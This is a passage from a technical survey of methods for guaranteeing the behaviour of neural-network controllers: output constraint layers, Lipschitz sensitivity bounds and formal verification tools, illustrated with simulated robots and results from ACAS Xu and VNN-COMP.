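Convex sets are poorly suited to some driving decisions. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, while the average of the two manoeuvres leads straight into it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) allows the permitted set to be a union of polyhedra, which are flat-sided regions such as "pass left" and "pass right". A classifier network estimates the distance from the raw output to each region, and an optimisation solver projects the output onto the region with the smallest estimate. The layer always scores empty regions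 worse than non-empty ones, so even a badly trained classifier can only pick a permitted region that is farther away than necessary. This may hurt performance but does not break the rule.

| Design | Rules it can enforce | Can the rules change with the input? | Guarantee | Work for each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Any | Yes | None | None |
| DC3 | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | Yes | Only in the limit of many steps, for linear rules | Repeated gradient steps |
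| RAYEN | Linear and several other convex types | No | Always | Direct formula |
| POLICE | Output is linear in the input over a region | Yes | Always | Direct formula |
| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows | Yes | Always | Direct formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear rules | Yes | Always | Direct formula for each group |
| ShardNet | Unions of polyhedra | Yes | Always | Classifier and optimisation solver |

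The guarantees marked "always" hold only if at least one action is permitted. Some physical limits are curved, and linear rules can only approximate them. Braking and cornering, for example, draw on the same tyre grip, so their combined acceleration must stay roughly inside a circle. *SOC-Net* (2026) addresses such limits, called second-order cone constraints, which cap the length of a vector. It converts the output into coordinates in which the limit has a fixed cone shape, corrects the output there and converts the result back.

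### Results on simulated robots

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The network received the robot's position, heading and speeds and commanded two accelerations. Barrier functions converted the requirement to avoid each obstacle into a linear limit on those accelerations at each state. For comparison, a conventional filter took commands from a hand-designed controller that ignored the obstacles and, at each step, solved an optimisation problem to find the nearest permitted command.

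| Controller | Average cost of the trajectory | Worst violation | Computing time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network trained with penalties | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's trajectory cost was 45% lower than the filter's and only 8% higher than the penalty-trained network's. The barrier limit is stricter than a ban on touching the obstacle, so the violations in the table are not necessarily collisions. In the example that Min and Azizan plot, the penalty-trained network and DC3 both appear to avoid the obstacles.

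Zhao and colleagues set a harder task, with three polygonal obstacles and limits on position, heading and both commands, for a total of 13 inequalities on two outputs. CAffNet violated none of them, while HardNet and a network trained with penalties each had a violation rate of 2.6%. HardNet's guarantee does not cover this task, which violates its full-row-rank assumption. But CAffNet's average cost was about 862,000, nearly twice HardNet's 451,000.

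In a later experiment in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) also let training adjust how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. The robot was a point that moved at whatever velocity the controller commanded. Conventional filters never broke a rule, but they scored between 379 and 1,095 (lower is better), depending on how the engineers had set this approach rate. CAffNet learned the rate and averaged 226, also without violations, though its results varied widely over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. It was only about 16% faster than the better-tuned filter, so HardNet's 200-fold speed advantage over a filter does not carry over to every design.

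Chung and Kousik used a double integrator, a mass that a controller pushes back and forth along a line. The network had to imitate a given controller without leaving a safe set, which was a union of two polyhedra. With ordinary training, its error was only 0.000008, but many of its moves left the set. A method that repairs the network after training made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3.

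These are all simulations of simple machines. Zhao and colleagues' second paper adds an aircraft model with seven state variables and three commands, in which CAffNet violated no geofence. Every controller received the exact state, and none of the networks used camera images.

### Training with the layer in place

An engineer could also train an ordinary network and attach the layer afterwards. When Zhao and colleagues tried this in the three-obstacle task, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. A network trained without the layer can learn to head straight for the goal. The layer then removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, which sometimes leaves almost nothing. If the layer is present during training, the training objective penalizes getting stuck, and the network can learn to go around the obstacle.

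There is still little evidence for this advantage. Zhao and colleagues report in their second paper that networks with an added filter got stuck more often than CAffNet, but they give no counts. HardNet's lower cost in the first robot experiment is also weak evidence, because the filter there corrected a hand-designed controller rather than a trained network.

A drawback of training through a projection is that it can map different raw outputs to the same action. In the two-output example, [3, 5] and [2, 6] both become [4, 4], so they have the same loss, and the gradient is zero along the line between them. The problem is worst with a single output. Suppose the braking car's minimum command is 0.50, the expert's command is 0.80 and the network's raw output is 0.30. The layer returns 0.50, which is too low, but a slightly higher raw output would still give 0.50. The gradient is therefore zero,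 and the network learns nothing from that example.

Min and Azizan reproduced this failure by training HardNet on a single data point. Adding a second point or taking larger training steps fixed it. They argue that the problem is rare in practice because networks train on many examples at once. They also suggest training without the layer for the first few rounds.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, found that lost gradients can matter even with large datasets. They tested networks on choosing investment portfolios and allocating ride-sharing cars. The ride-sharing network met 72% of demand with nearest-point projection and 84% with HardNet, RAYEN, DC3 or their own method. Their method pulls every raw output towards a point inside the permitted set, and different raw outputs give different results. This preserves some gradient everywhere,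 although it becomes very small far outside the set.

The output can approach the edge of the set but never reach it, so a braking controller with this layer could not command exactly full braking. The layer also changes outputs that were already permitted, so Schneider and Kuhn do not recommend adding it to a network after training.

### What the layer depends on

A constraint layer enforces whatever set an engineer gives it, including a wrong one. Chung and Kousik tested this by running ShardNet with safe sets that other networks had learned. With two sets they had formally verified, all 3,000 simulated runs stayed safe. With an unverified set, 0.67% of runs broke the safety rule, and 0.17% reached a state where the layer had no permitted action. They note that ShardNet needs a backup controller in such states.

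The braking car shows how easily such a mistake can arise. Its minimum-braking rule comes from the formula for constant deceleration, but the car updates its command only every 0.05 s. Suppose it is 0.10 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s, and the network always brakes as gently as the rule allows. The rule requires a command of 0.46, then 0.57, and then 1.16, which is more than the brake can deliver, so the car hits the obstacle at just under 0.5 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped it with about 1 cm to spare. The layer worked correctly, but the rule should have accounted for the time between updates.

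The layer also depends on the measured state, so it accepts too little braking when the perception network overestimates the distance. If engineers could prove that the estimate is never more than 10 m too high, they could subtract 10 m before applying the rule. The layer cannot provide that proof, which would have to cover the perception network's response to every image the camera might produce.

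## What does a limit on the network's sensitivity guarantee?

A limit on sensitivity guarantees that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Engineers can use it to extend a test result from one image to similar images, which is part of what a proof about a perception network needs. The limit alone does not show that the output on the first image is accurate. Suppose the braking car's perception network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 2 m on one image, and its estimate changes by at most 20 m per unit of change in the image. On any image within 0.1 units of the first that shows the obstacle at the same distance, the estimate can be at most 2 m higher, so it is at most 4 m too high.

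The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Any larger number is also a valid bound, but a less useful one. Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise, so the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

### What one grey level can do

If each pixel's brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. Changing every pixel of a 32-by-32 image by one grey level moves the image a Euclidean distance of √1024/255 = 32/255, or about 0.125. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, the brake command could change by up to about 1.25, which is more than its whole range, so the limit doesn't rule out any command. With a constant of 1, the command could change by at most about 0.125.

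Larger images make this much harder. A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1/255 produces an image about 1.5 away from the original. Even a constant of 1 allows that change to swing the output from no braking to full braking. Keeping the change in braking below 0.1 requires a constant of about 0.066, compared with 0.8 for the small grey image.

A constant that low also restricts responses the car needs. Suppose a distant obstacle covers four pixels of the small image and darkens each by 0.2. This changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.4, so with a constant of 1 the brake command can change by at most 0.4. Brightening the whole image by just over three grey levels changes it by the same distance, so a limit that allows a strong response to the obstacle must also allow one to a slight change in exposure.

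### Multiplying the layers

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each number. The added vector cancels out when two inputs are compared. The matrix can stretch the difference between them by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never have a slope above 1, so they can't stretch it further. Applying this to each layer in turn gives

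L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this bound and corrects some constants in earlier work, such as the sigmoid's steepest slope, which is 1/4 rather than 1.

The product of the layers' norms is easy to compute but often far too high, because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and after a ReLU, the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Both matrices have norm 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million, but the true constant is still 1.

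Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for small ReLU networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Searching for two inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible, relative to the distance between the inputs, gives a lower bound. This helps judge an upper bound but doesn't guarantee a limit on the network's sensitivity.

Attention, the operation central to the transformers behind large language models, is even harder to bound. Luo and colleagues explain that its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so it has a finite bound within a limited region but usually none over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified attention and limited the weights of a text model with 145 million parameters. With a bound of 10, the model's accuracy was 21%, against 39.4% for an ordinary model.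 To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the bound to 10^264. The largest internal value in that network on a batch of 393,000 text fragments was only 160, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case that the bound allows.

### A tighter bound

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which uses more information about the activation functions. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference just before neuron i's activation function, Δzᵢ the difference just after it, and Δy the difference in the network's output. Because the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, Δzᵢ has the same sign as Δvᵢ and is no larger. Hence

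Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP assigns each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and Δz, including combinations that the network can't produce. In the real network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Every term is quadratic in the differences, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the best ρ and λ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle reliably at moderate sizes.

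For the doubling and halving layers above, the weights 0.25 and 4 give ρ = 1, which is exact. A version of LipSDP that needs less computation uses one weight for the whole layer. Its best bound on this example is 2.125, about twice the true constant and half the product bound.

The drawback of LipSDP is its computing time. For a single hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. They handled a network of 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds for the pieces, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) later broke the large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the simple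 product, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

The original LipSDP paper also proposed a third version, which added terms linking pairs of neurons and was meant to give even tighter bounds. The proof for this version contained an error, and other researchers found a counterexample. The versions with one weight per neuron or per layer remain sound.

### Building the limit into the network

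Designers can choose layers that cannot exceed a limit instead of measuring the constant after training. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its own norm, W = V/‖V‖, so every layer has norm 1 and the whole network has a bound of 1. Multiplying the output by L changes the bound to L. However, the division scales all directions by the same factor, so only the direction that V stretched most keeps its length, and signals in other directions can fade from layer to layer.

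Orthogonal layers prevent this fading. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves the input's length. The Cayley transform turns any square matrix P into an orthogonal matrix W by computing A = P − Pᵀ and then W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, so ordinary gradient training can adjust P freely. An alternative that takes less computation, the almost-orthogonal layer, rescales the columns of a matrix so that the matrix's norm is at most 1.

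Both approaches still rely on the product of the norms. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, built the LipSDP condition into the layer itself. Their sandwich layer computes

h_out = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b),

where σ is the activation function. A and B are the two halves of a matrix with orthonormal rows, which a Cayley transform supplies. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that rescales each neuron's input and reverses the scaling afterwards. Every such layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, whatever values training gives the free parameters. Chains of these layers can represent every network that meets the LipSDP condition for a chosen limit, and no others. A weight matrix can have a norm above 1 if its neighbours compensate, as in the doubling and halving example. In one trained network with a bound of 1, the product of the norms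 was 65.9.

Wang and Manchester tested how close each design could get to its slope limit by fitting networks to a function that jumps between 0 and 1. With a limit of 10, the best possible fit replaces each jump with a ramp 0.1 wide. The steepest slope they found was 94% of the limit for sandwich layers, 64.5% for orthogonal layers and 47.9% for almost-orthogonal ones. Falling short of the limit makes a network less flexible without strengthening its guarantee.

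*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proposes a faster training method for larger networks. It examines each weight matrix only within a small random subspace and penalises excessive stretching there. On handwritten digits, the bound fell from 140.6 to 10.3, while accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8%. The guarantee holds only with high probability, although multiplying the norms of the finished layers would give a certain one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method trained a network with 63% accuracy about 19 times faster than a competing method, but the bound was still about 65,000. These networks classify images, and a bound that large would be useless for a controller whose brake command lies between 0 and 1.

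### Penalties that only encourage smoothness

Walking robots trained in simulation often jitter on real hardware, and several humanoid projects have responded with a gradient penalty. During training, the computer measures the policy's slope at the observations the robot encounters and penalizes the policy if the slope exceeds a target. This can make the policy smoother, but as a soft constraint it does not guarantee that the slope meets the target at those observations, and it does not check the slope anywhere else.

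*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) gave such a penalty a physical meaning. The policy sends target angles to the joints 50 times per second, and a conventional controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. When a push moves a joint, the robot feels softer if the policy moves the target the same way and stiffer if it moves the target the opposite way. The effective stiffness is approximately K_p(I − αJ), where K_p is the stiffness of the joint controller, J is the policy's slope with respect to the joint angles and α = 0.25 scales the policy's output. He and Nakamura could therefore turn a desired stiffness limit for, say, a hand into a penalty on the policy.

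Dropping a 2.5 kg weight tied by a rope to a real Unitree G1 robot's hand caused oscillations that settled in 1.2 seconds with the penalty and 2.4 seconds without it. In simulated walking, the penalty reduced jitter in the commands by about a quarter and average energy use by more than a third, but jitter in the joint speeds rose.

The same work shows why a penalty cannot replace a proved limit. In a simulated test with a 40 N load on one hand, He and Nakamura set the stiffness limit to 200 N/m and measured about 400 N/m. They also tried a simpler penalty from earlier humanoid research, which uses a single target for the policy's whole slope. They set the target to 2.0, which they report is close to the lowest value at which the robot stays stable. Proved limits are possible on humanoids, and He and Nakamura cite a project that used spectral normalisation for walking.

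### What a limit costs in performance

The clearest comparison of controller designs comes from Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. They trained policies to play the video game Pong from greyscale images, where a perfect score is 21 and a total defeat is −21. They searched for the smallest disturbance to the images that would make each policy lose. The results are averages over four training runs.

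| Type of layer | Proved limit | Score without attack | Smallest Euclidean attack that beat the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | Not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | More than 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

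With a limit of 10, the sandwich policy withstood disturbances at least ten times larger than the ordinary one and lost less than a point of its score. A policy trained with spectral normalisation at the same limit never learned to win. How much performance is lost for robustness thus depends heavily on how the designer enforces the limit. The attack sizes come from a search, so a better search might find smaller attacks that succeed.

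Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. When the measurements were delayed by 0.1 s, an ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum up, but one with a limit of 4 could. Without the delay, their rewards were nearly equal, at −153 and −157. Tightening the limit to 3 made performance worse, because the best policy for this task switches the motor sharply from one direction to the other.

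The pattern is similar for policies trained by imitation. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, trained policies on 100 recorded expert runs and then disturbed what the policies observed. Without a limit on sensitivity, the policy for a simulated humanoid scored 5,399 in normal conditions and 2,348 under the worst attack. With a target limit of 5, it scored 5,313 and 3,548. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the limit raised the score under the worst attack only from 186 to 207, compared with about 480 in normal conditions.

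Wu and colleagues also prove that if each observation is off by at most a small ε, the total reward falls by at most αLε. For a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation,

α = (L_r + γR·L_P/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ).

Here R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and L_r and L_P measure how quickly the reward and the probabilities of the next state can change. With γ = 0.99 and R, L_r and L_P all equal to 1, α is 10,000. By the formula, a policy with L = 5 and observation errors of up to 0.03 could then lose up to 1,500 points. The total reward can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is true but uninformative. The theorem also assumes that L_P is finite, which is false for a fully predictable plant such as the braking car, because even a tiny change in the command leads with certainty to a different next state and the probabilities jump.

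Research on image classifiers suggests that bigger networks and more data can recover some of the lost performance. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that networks with a billion parameters achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no disturbance up to a given size would change the answer. It rose by 8% for disturbances of size 1, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about two-thirds of a grey level. More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a measurement on small photographs in which each doubling of the data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

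### Smooth but wrong

A limit on the network's sensitivity restricts only how sharply its output can change as its input changes. Even the strictest limit permits a controller that never brakes, so the correct behaviour has to come from training.

Some tasks call for abrupt changes in the command. If an obstacle ahead of a car shifts gradually from the right side of the lane to the left, the car should switch from passing it on the left to passing it on the right. Under any policy whose steering command varies continuously with the image, the command must be straight ahead for some position of the obstacle. A low Lipschitz constant L widens the dangerous range around that position. If −1 is full left and +1 is full right, the image must change by at least 1/L for the command to go from −0.5 to +0.5. For a 32-by-32 image, that is a change of less than one grey level in every pixel when L =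 10, and about eight when L = 1.

A designer can avoid intermediate steering by having the network score "left" and "right" separately and choosing the higher score. Fazlyab and colleagues show that if the scores differ by m and the network's sensitivity limit is L, no disturbance smaller than m/(√2·L) can reverse the choice. With m = 1 and L = 1, this covers a change of five grey levels in every pixel of the small image. But the guaranteed tolerance shrinks to zero as the scores approach a tie, where noise could make the car switch back and forth. A controller that stores its choice and keeps it for a while can avoid this, but a proof must then include the stored choice in the state.

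The best argument for sensitivity limits is that other proofs can use them. A controller's Lipschitz constant limits how strongly it can amplify a disturbance. Some stability proofs require such a bound, including ones based on Lyapunov functions or on showing that neighbouring trajectories converge.

A limit on sensitivity also bounds the network's outputs at inputs that haven't been tested. The braking car's control network has only two inputs, distance in metres and speed in metres per second. If its constant were 0.05, an engineer could evaluate the network at about 23,000 evenly spaced points and know the command at any input between them to within 0.01. This approach is infeasible for the perception network, because even with only two brightness values per pixel, a grid for 32-by-32 images would have more than 10^308 points.

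## Can every output of a trained network be bounded in advance?

Yes, given a range for each input, a program can calculate limits that no output of a trained network will exceed, without trying the inputs one at a time. The calculation needs only the network's weights and those ranges, not a model of the car or the camera. However, quick calculations often give limits too loose to prove anything useful, and exact ones can take impractically long.

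### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

If x is negative, the second term is 0 and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is positive, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each operation in the network in turn. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound but three times as wide as the exact one, because the method ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

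Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by keeping track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The first ReLU's input is never negative here, so it equals x + 1 exactly. The second ReLU's input can have either sign. Its upper line joins the two ends of its graph and has the formula (x + 1)/2. Its lower line can be αx for any slope α between 0 and 1, because all these lines stay on or below the graph. Since y subtracts the second ReLU, the upper line gives the lower limit on y, and the lower line gives the upper limit:

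(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1) − αx.

The left side is never below 0. The right side equals 1 + (1 − α)x, which has a maximum of 2 − α at x = 1. The enclosure is therefore 0 to 2 when the slope α is 0, and 0 to 1, which is exact, when α is 1. Both are sound, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network, so modern verifiers search for it.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 also gives the exact answer. On the left half the second ReLU is always 0, and on the right half it equals x, so neither half needs relaxation. Interval arithmetic gains less from splitting. On a piece of width w in the right half, it gives an upper limit of 1 + w, so proving y ≤ 1.01 there would take 100 pieces.

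### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same steps to large networks. It treats a network as a sequence of simple operations and finds linear bounds for each. Multiplying by a weight matrix is already linear, so it needs no relaxation. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Li and colleagues give similar bounds for sines, products and other operations. Products are hard to bound tightly. If two numbers each lie between 0 and 1 and both equal 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the standard linear bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Attention multiplies computed values, which helps explain why transformers are hard to verify.

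Suppose the aim is to prove that an output y is always positive. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards. If y is a weighted sum of ReLUs, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear lower limit on y in terms of the previous layer. Repeating the step back to the input gives

y ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

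for every input in the box, which is the set defined by the ranges. The right side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper end. If that smallest value is above zero, the property is proved.

The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, the limits on its input, which the verifier first computes by running the same calculation on the earlier part of the network. Li and colleagues report that one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier then adjusts the slopes α to raise the lower limit. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the limit is still sound if the adjustment stops early, though it may be looser.

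If the limit is still not above zero, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. It sets aside the pieces it has proved and keeps splitting the others. The verifier can cut the input box across its longest side, but it often works better to cut the input with the largest product of width and coefficient in a linear bound. Suppose a linear bound on the braking car's command changes by 0.01 per metre of distance and 0.05 per m/s of speed. Over the full ranges of 60 m and 30 m/s, distance changes the bound by 0.6 and speed changes it by 1.5, so the verifier should cut the speed range.

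Splitting input ranges is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would create 2^3072 boxes. The verifier can instead split on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs to it as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, and the β in the verifier's name refers to the technique for including these extra conditions in the bounds. A ReLU network has a finite number of combinations of these cases, so the search can in principle always reach an answer. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, so in practice the verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

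Before calculating any bounds, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample. It starts from many inputs, follows the gradient towards a violation and moves any input that leaves the box back inside. If it finds a violation, the property is false. If not, it tries calculating bounds once and then uses branch and bound, with further searches in the smaller boxes. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

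Results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) indicate how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and optimised slopes but never split. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

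An older approach gives a general-purpose solver an exact description of the network. In a mixed-integer program, the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. The second ReLU in the small example, r = ReLU(x), becomes

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x, r ≤ s, r ≤ x + 1 − s, where s is 0 or 1.

Setting s to 0 forces r to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces r to equal x. If s could be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints would only require r to be at most (x + 1)/2, the upper line from the linear relaxation. Satisfiability solvers treat the same two settings as logical cases.

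Li and colleagues argue that these methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The two approaches overlap, since α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, a competing verifier, combines a satisfiability search with bounds on the network.

Everett notes that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that could quickly decide whether any given network has a counterexample could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic problems with no known fast general method.

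Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark for the competition turns logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. For the condition "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1, so a second set of neurons can rule out values in between. Adding up these terms gives a network that can output zero only if some assignment of true and false meets every condition. Deciding whether the network can output zero is therefore as hard as solving the formula.

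Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. A verifier can be sound and fast if it sometimes answers "unknown", and many networks are easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds. The largest problem had 100 variables, which allow about 10^30 combinations. However, some small networks are hard to verify, and users often cannot tell in advance how long a verifier will need.

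### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks became the standard early test of verification on a realistic safety problem. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. A network takes five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft and scores five turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

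An engineer might require that "no turn" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. This requirement is easy to state as ranges for the five inputs and comparisons between the outputs.

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues developed a solver for such questions and tested it on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They reported that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, then corrects them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, so it often avoids checking most of the possible cases.

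The standard version of the test checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, 186 checks in all. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN took 0.3 to 2.5 seconds on many of them, though some of the improvement over the original times comes from faster hardware.

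The tools proved 139 of the properties and refuted 47. Each refutation includes an input for which the network violates the property, so engineers can examine the failure. They would have to analyze the closed loop to determine whether such a failure could lead to a collision.

### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools since 2020, tests them on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. It won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, on a larger set of benchmarks. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with the AI coding agent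 Claude Code, came second that year with 3,108.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
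| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. There were only 18 such questions, and some allowed changes to just one pixel, while the transformer questions allowed every value in the image to change by one grey level. The designers had also removed images that a simpler method could verify and most of those with counterexamples. The 61.5% therefore applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of how often verification would succeed on ordinary images.

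Even networks trained to be easier to verify can take too long to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. On one task, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images that were both correct and proved robust fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. The share that timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

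### When verifiers disagree

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. Anyone can easily check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but proofs are much harder to check because most tools report only that they succeeded.

In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not another because of rounding. When the organisers allowed for an error of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. Under their tighter rules for 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment.

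In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, including many that α,β-CROWN could not settle, but whether those proofs are sound is still disputed. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most of the images with counterexamples. Elsewhere in the competition, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its transformer results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

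A third tool, SobolBox, shows why sampling cannot replace a sound bound. It estimates a network's output range by testing selected inputs and searching near the extremes. In 2025 it reported that 795 of 1,080 properties in a benchmark of sentence classifiers were true. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found only 433 true, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

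The organisers now also include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of these 60 problems correctly, and its answer to the other was its only incorrect one in the main track. NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and 8 incorrectly. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Which inputs does a proof cover?

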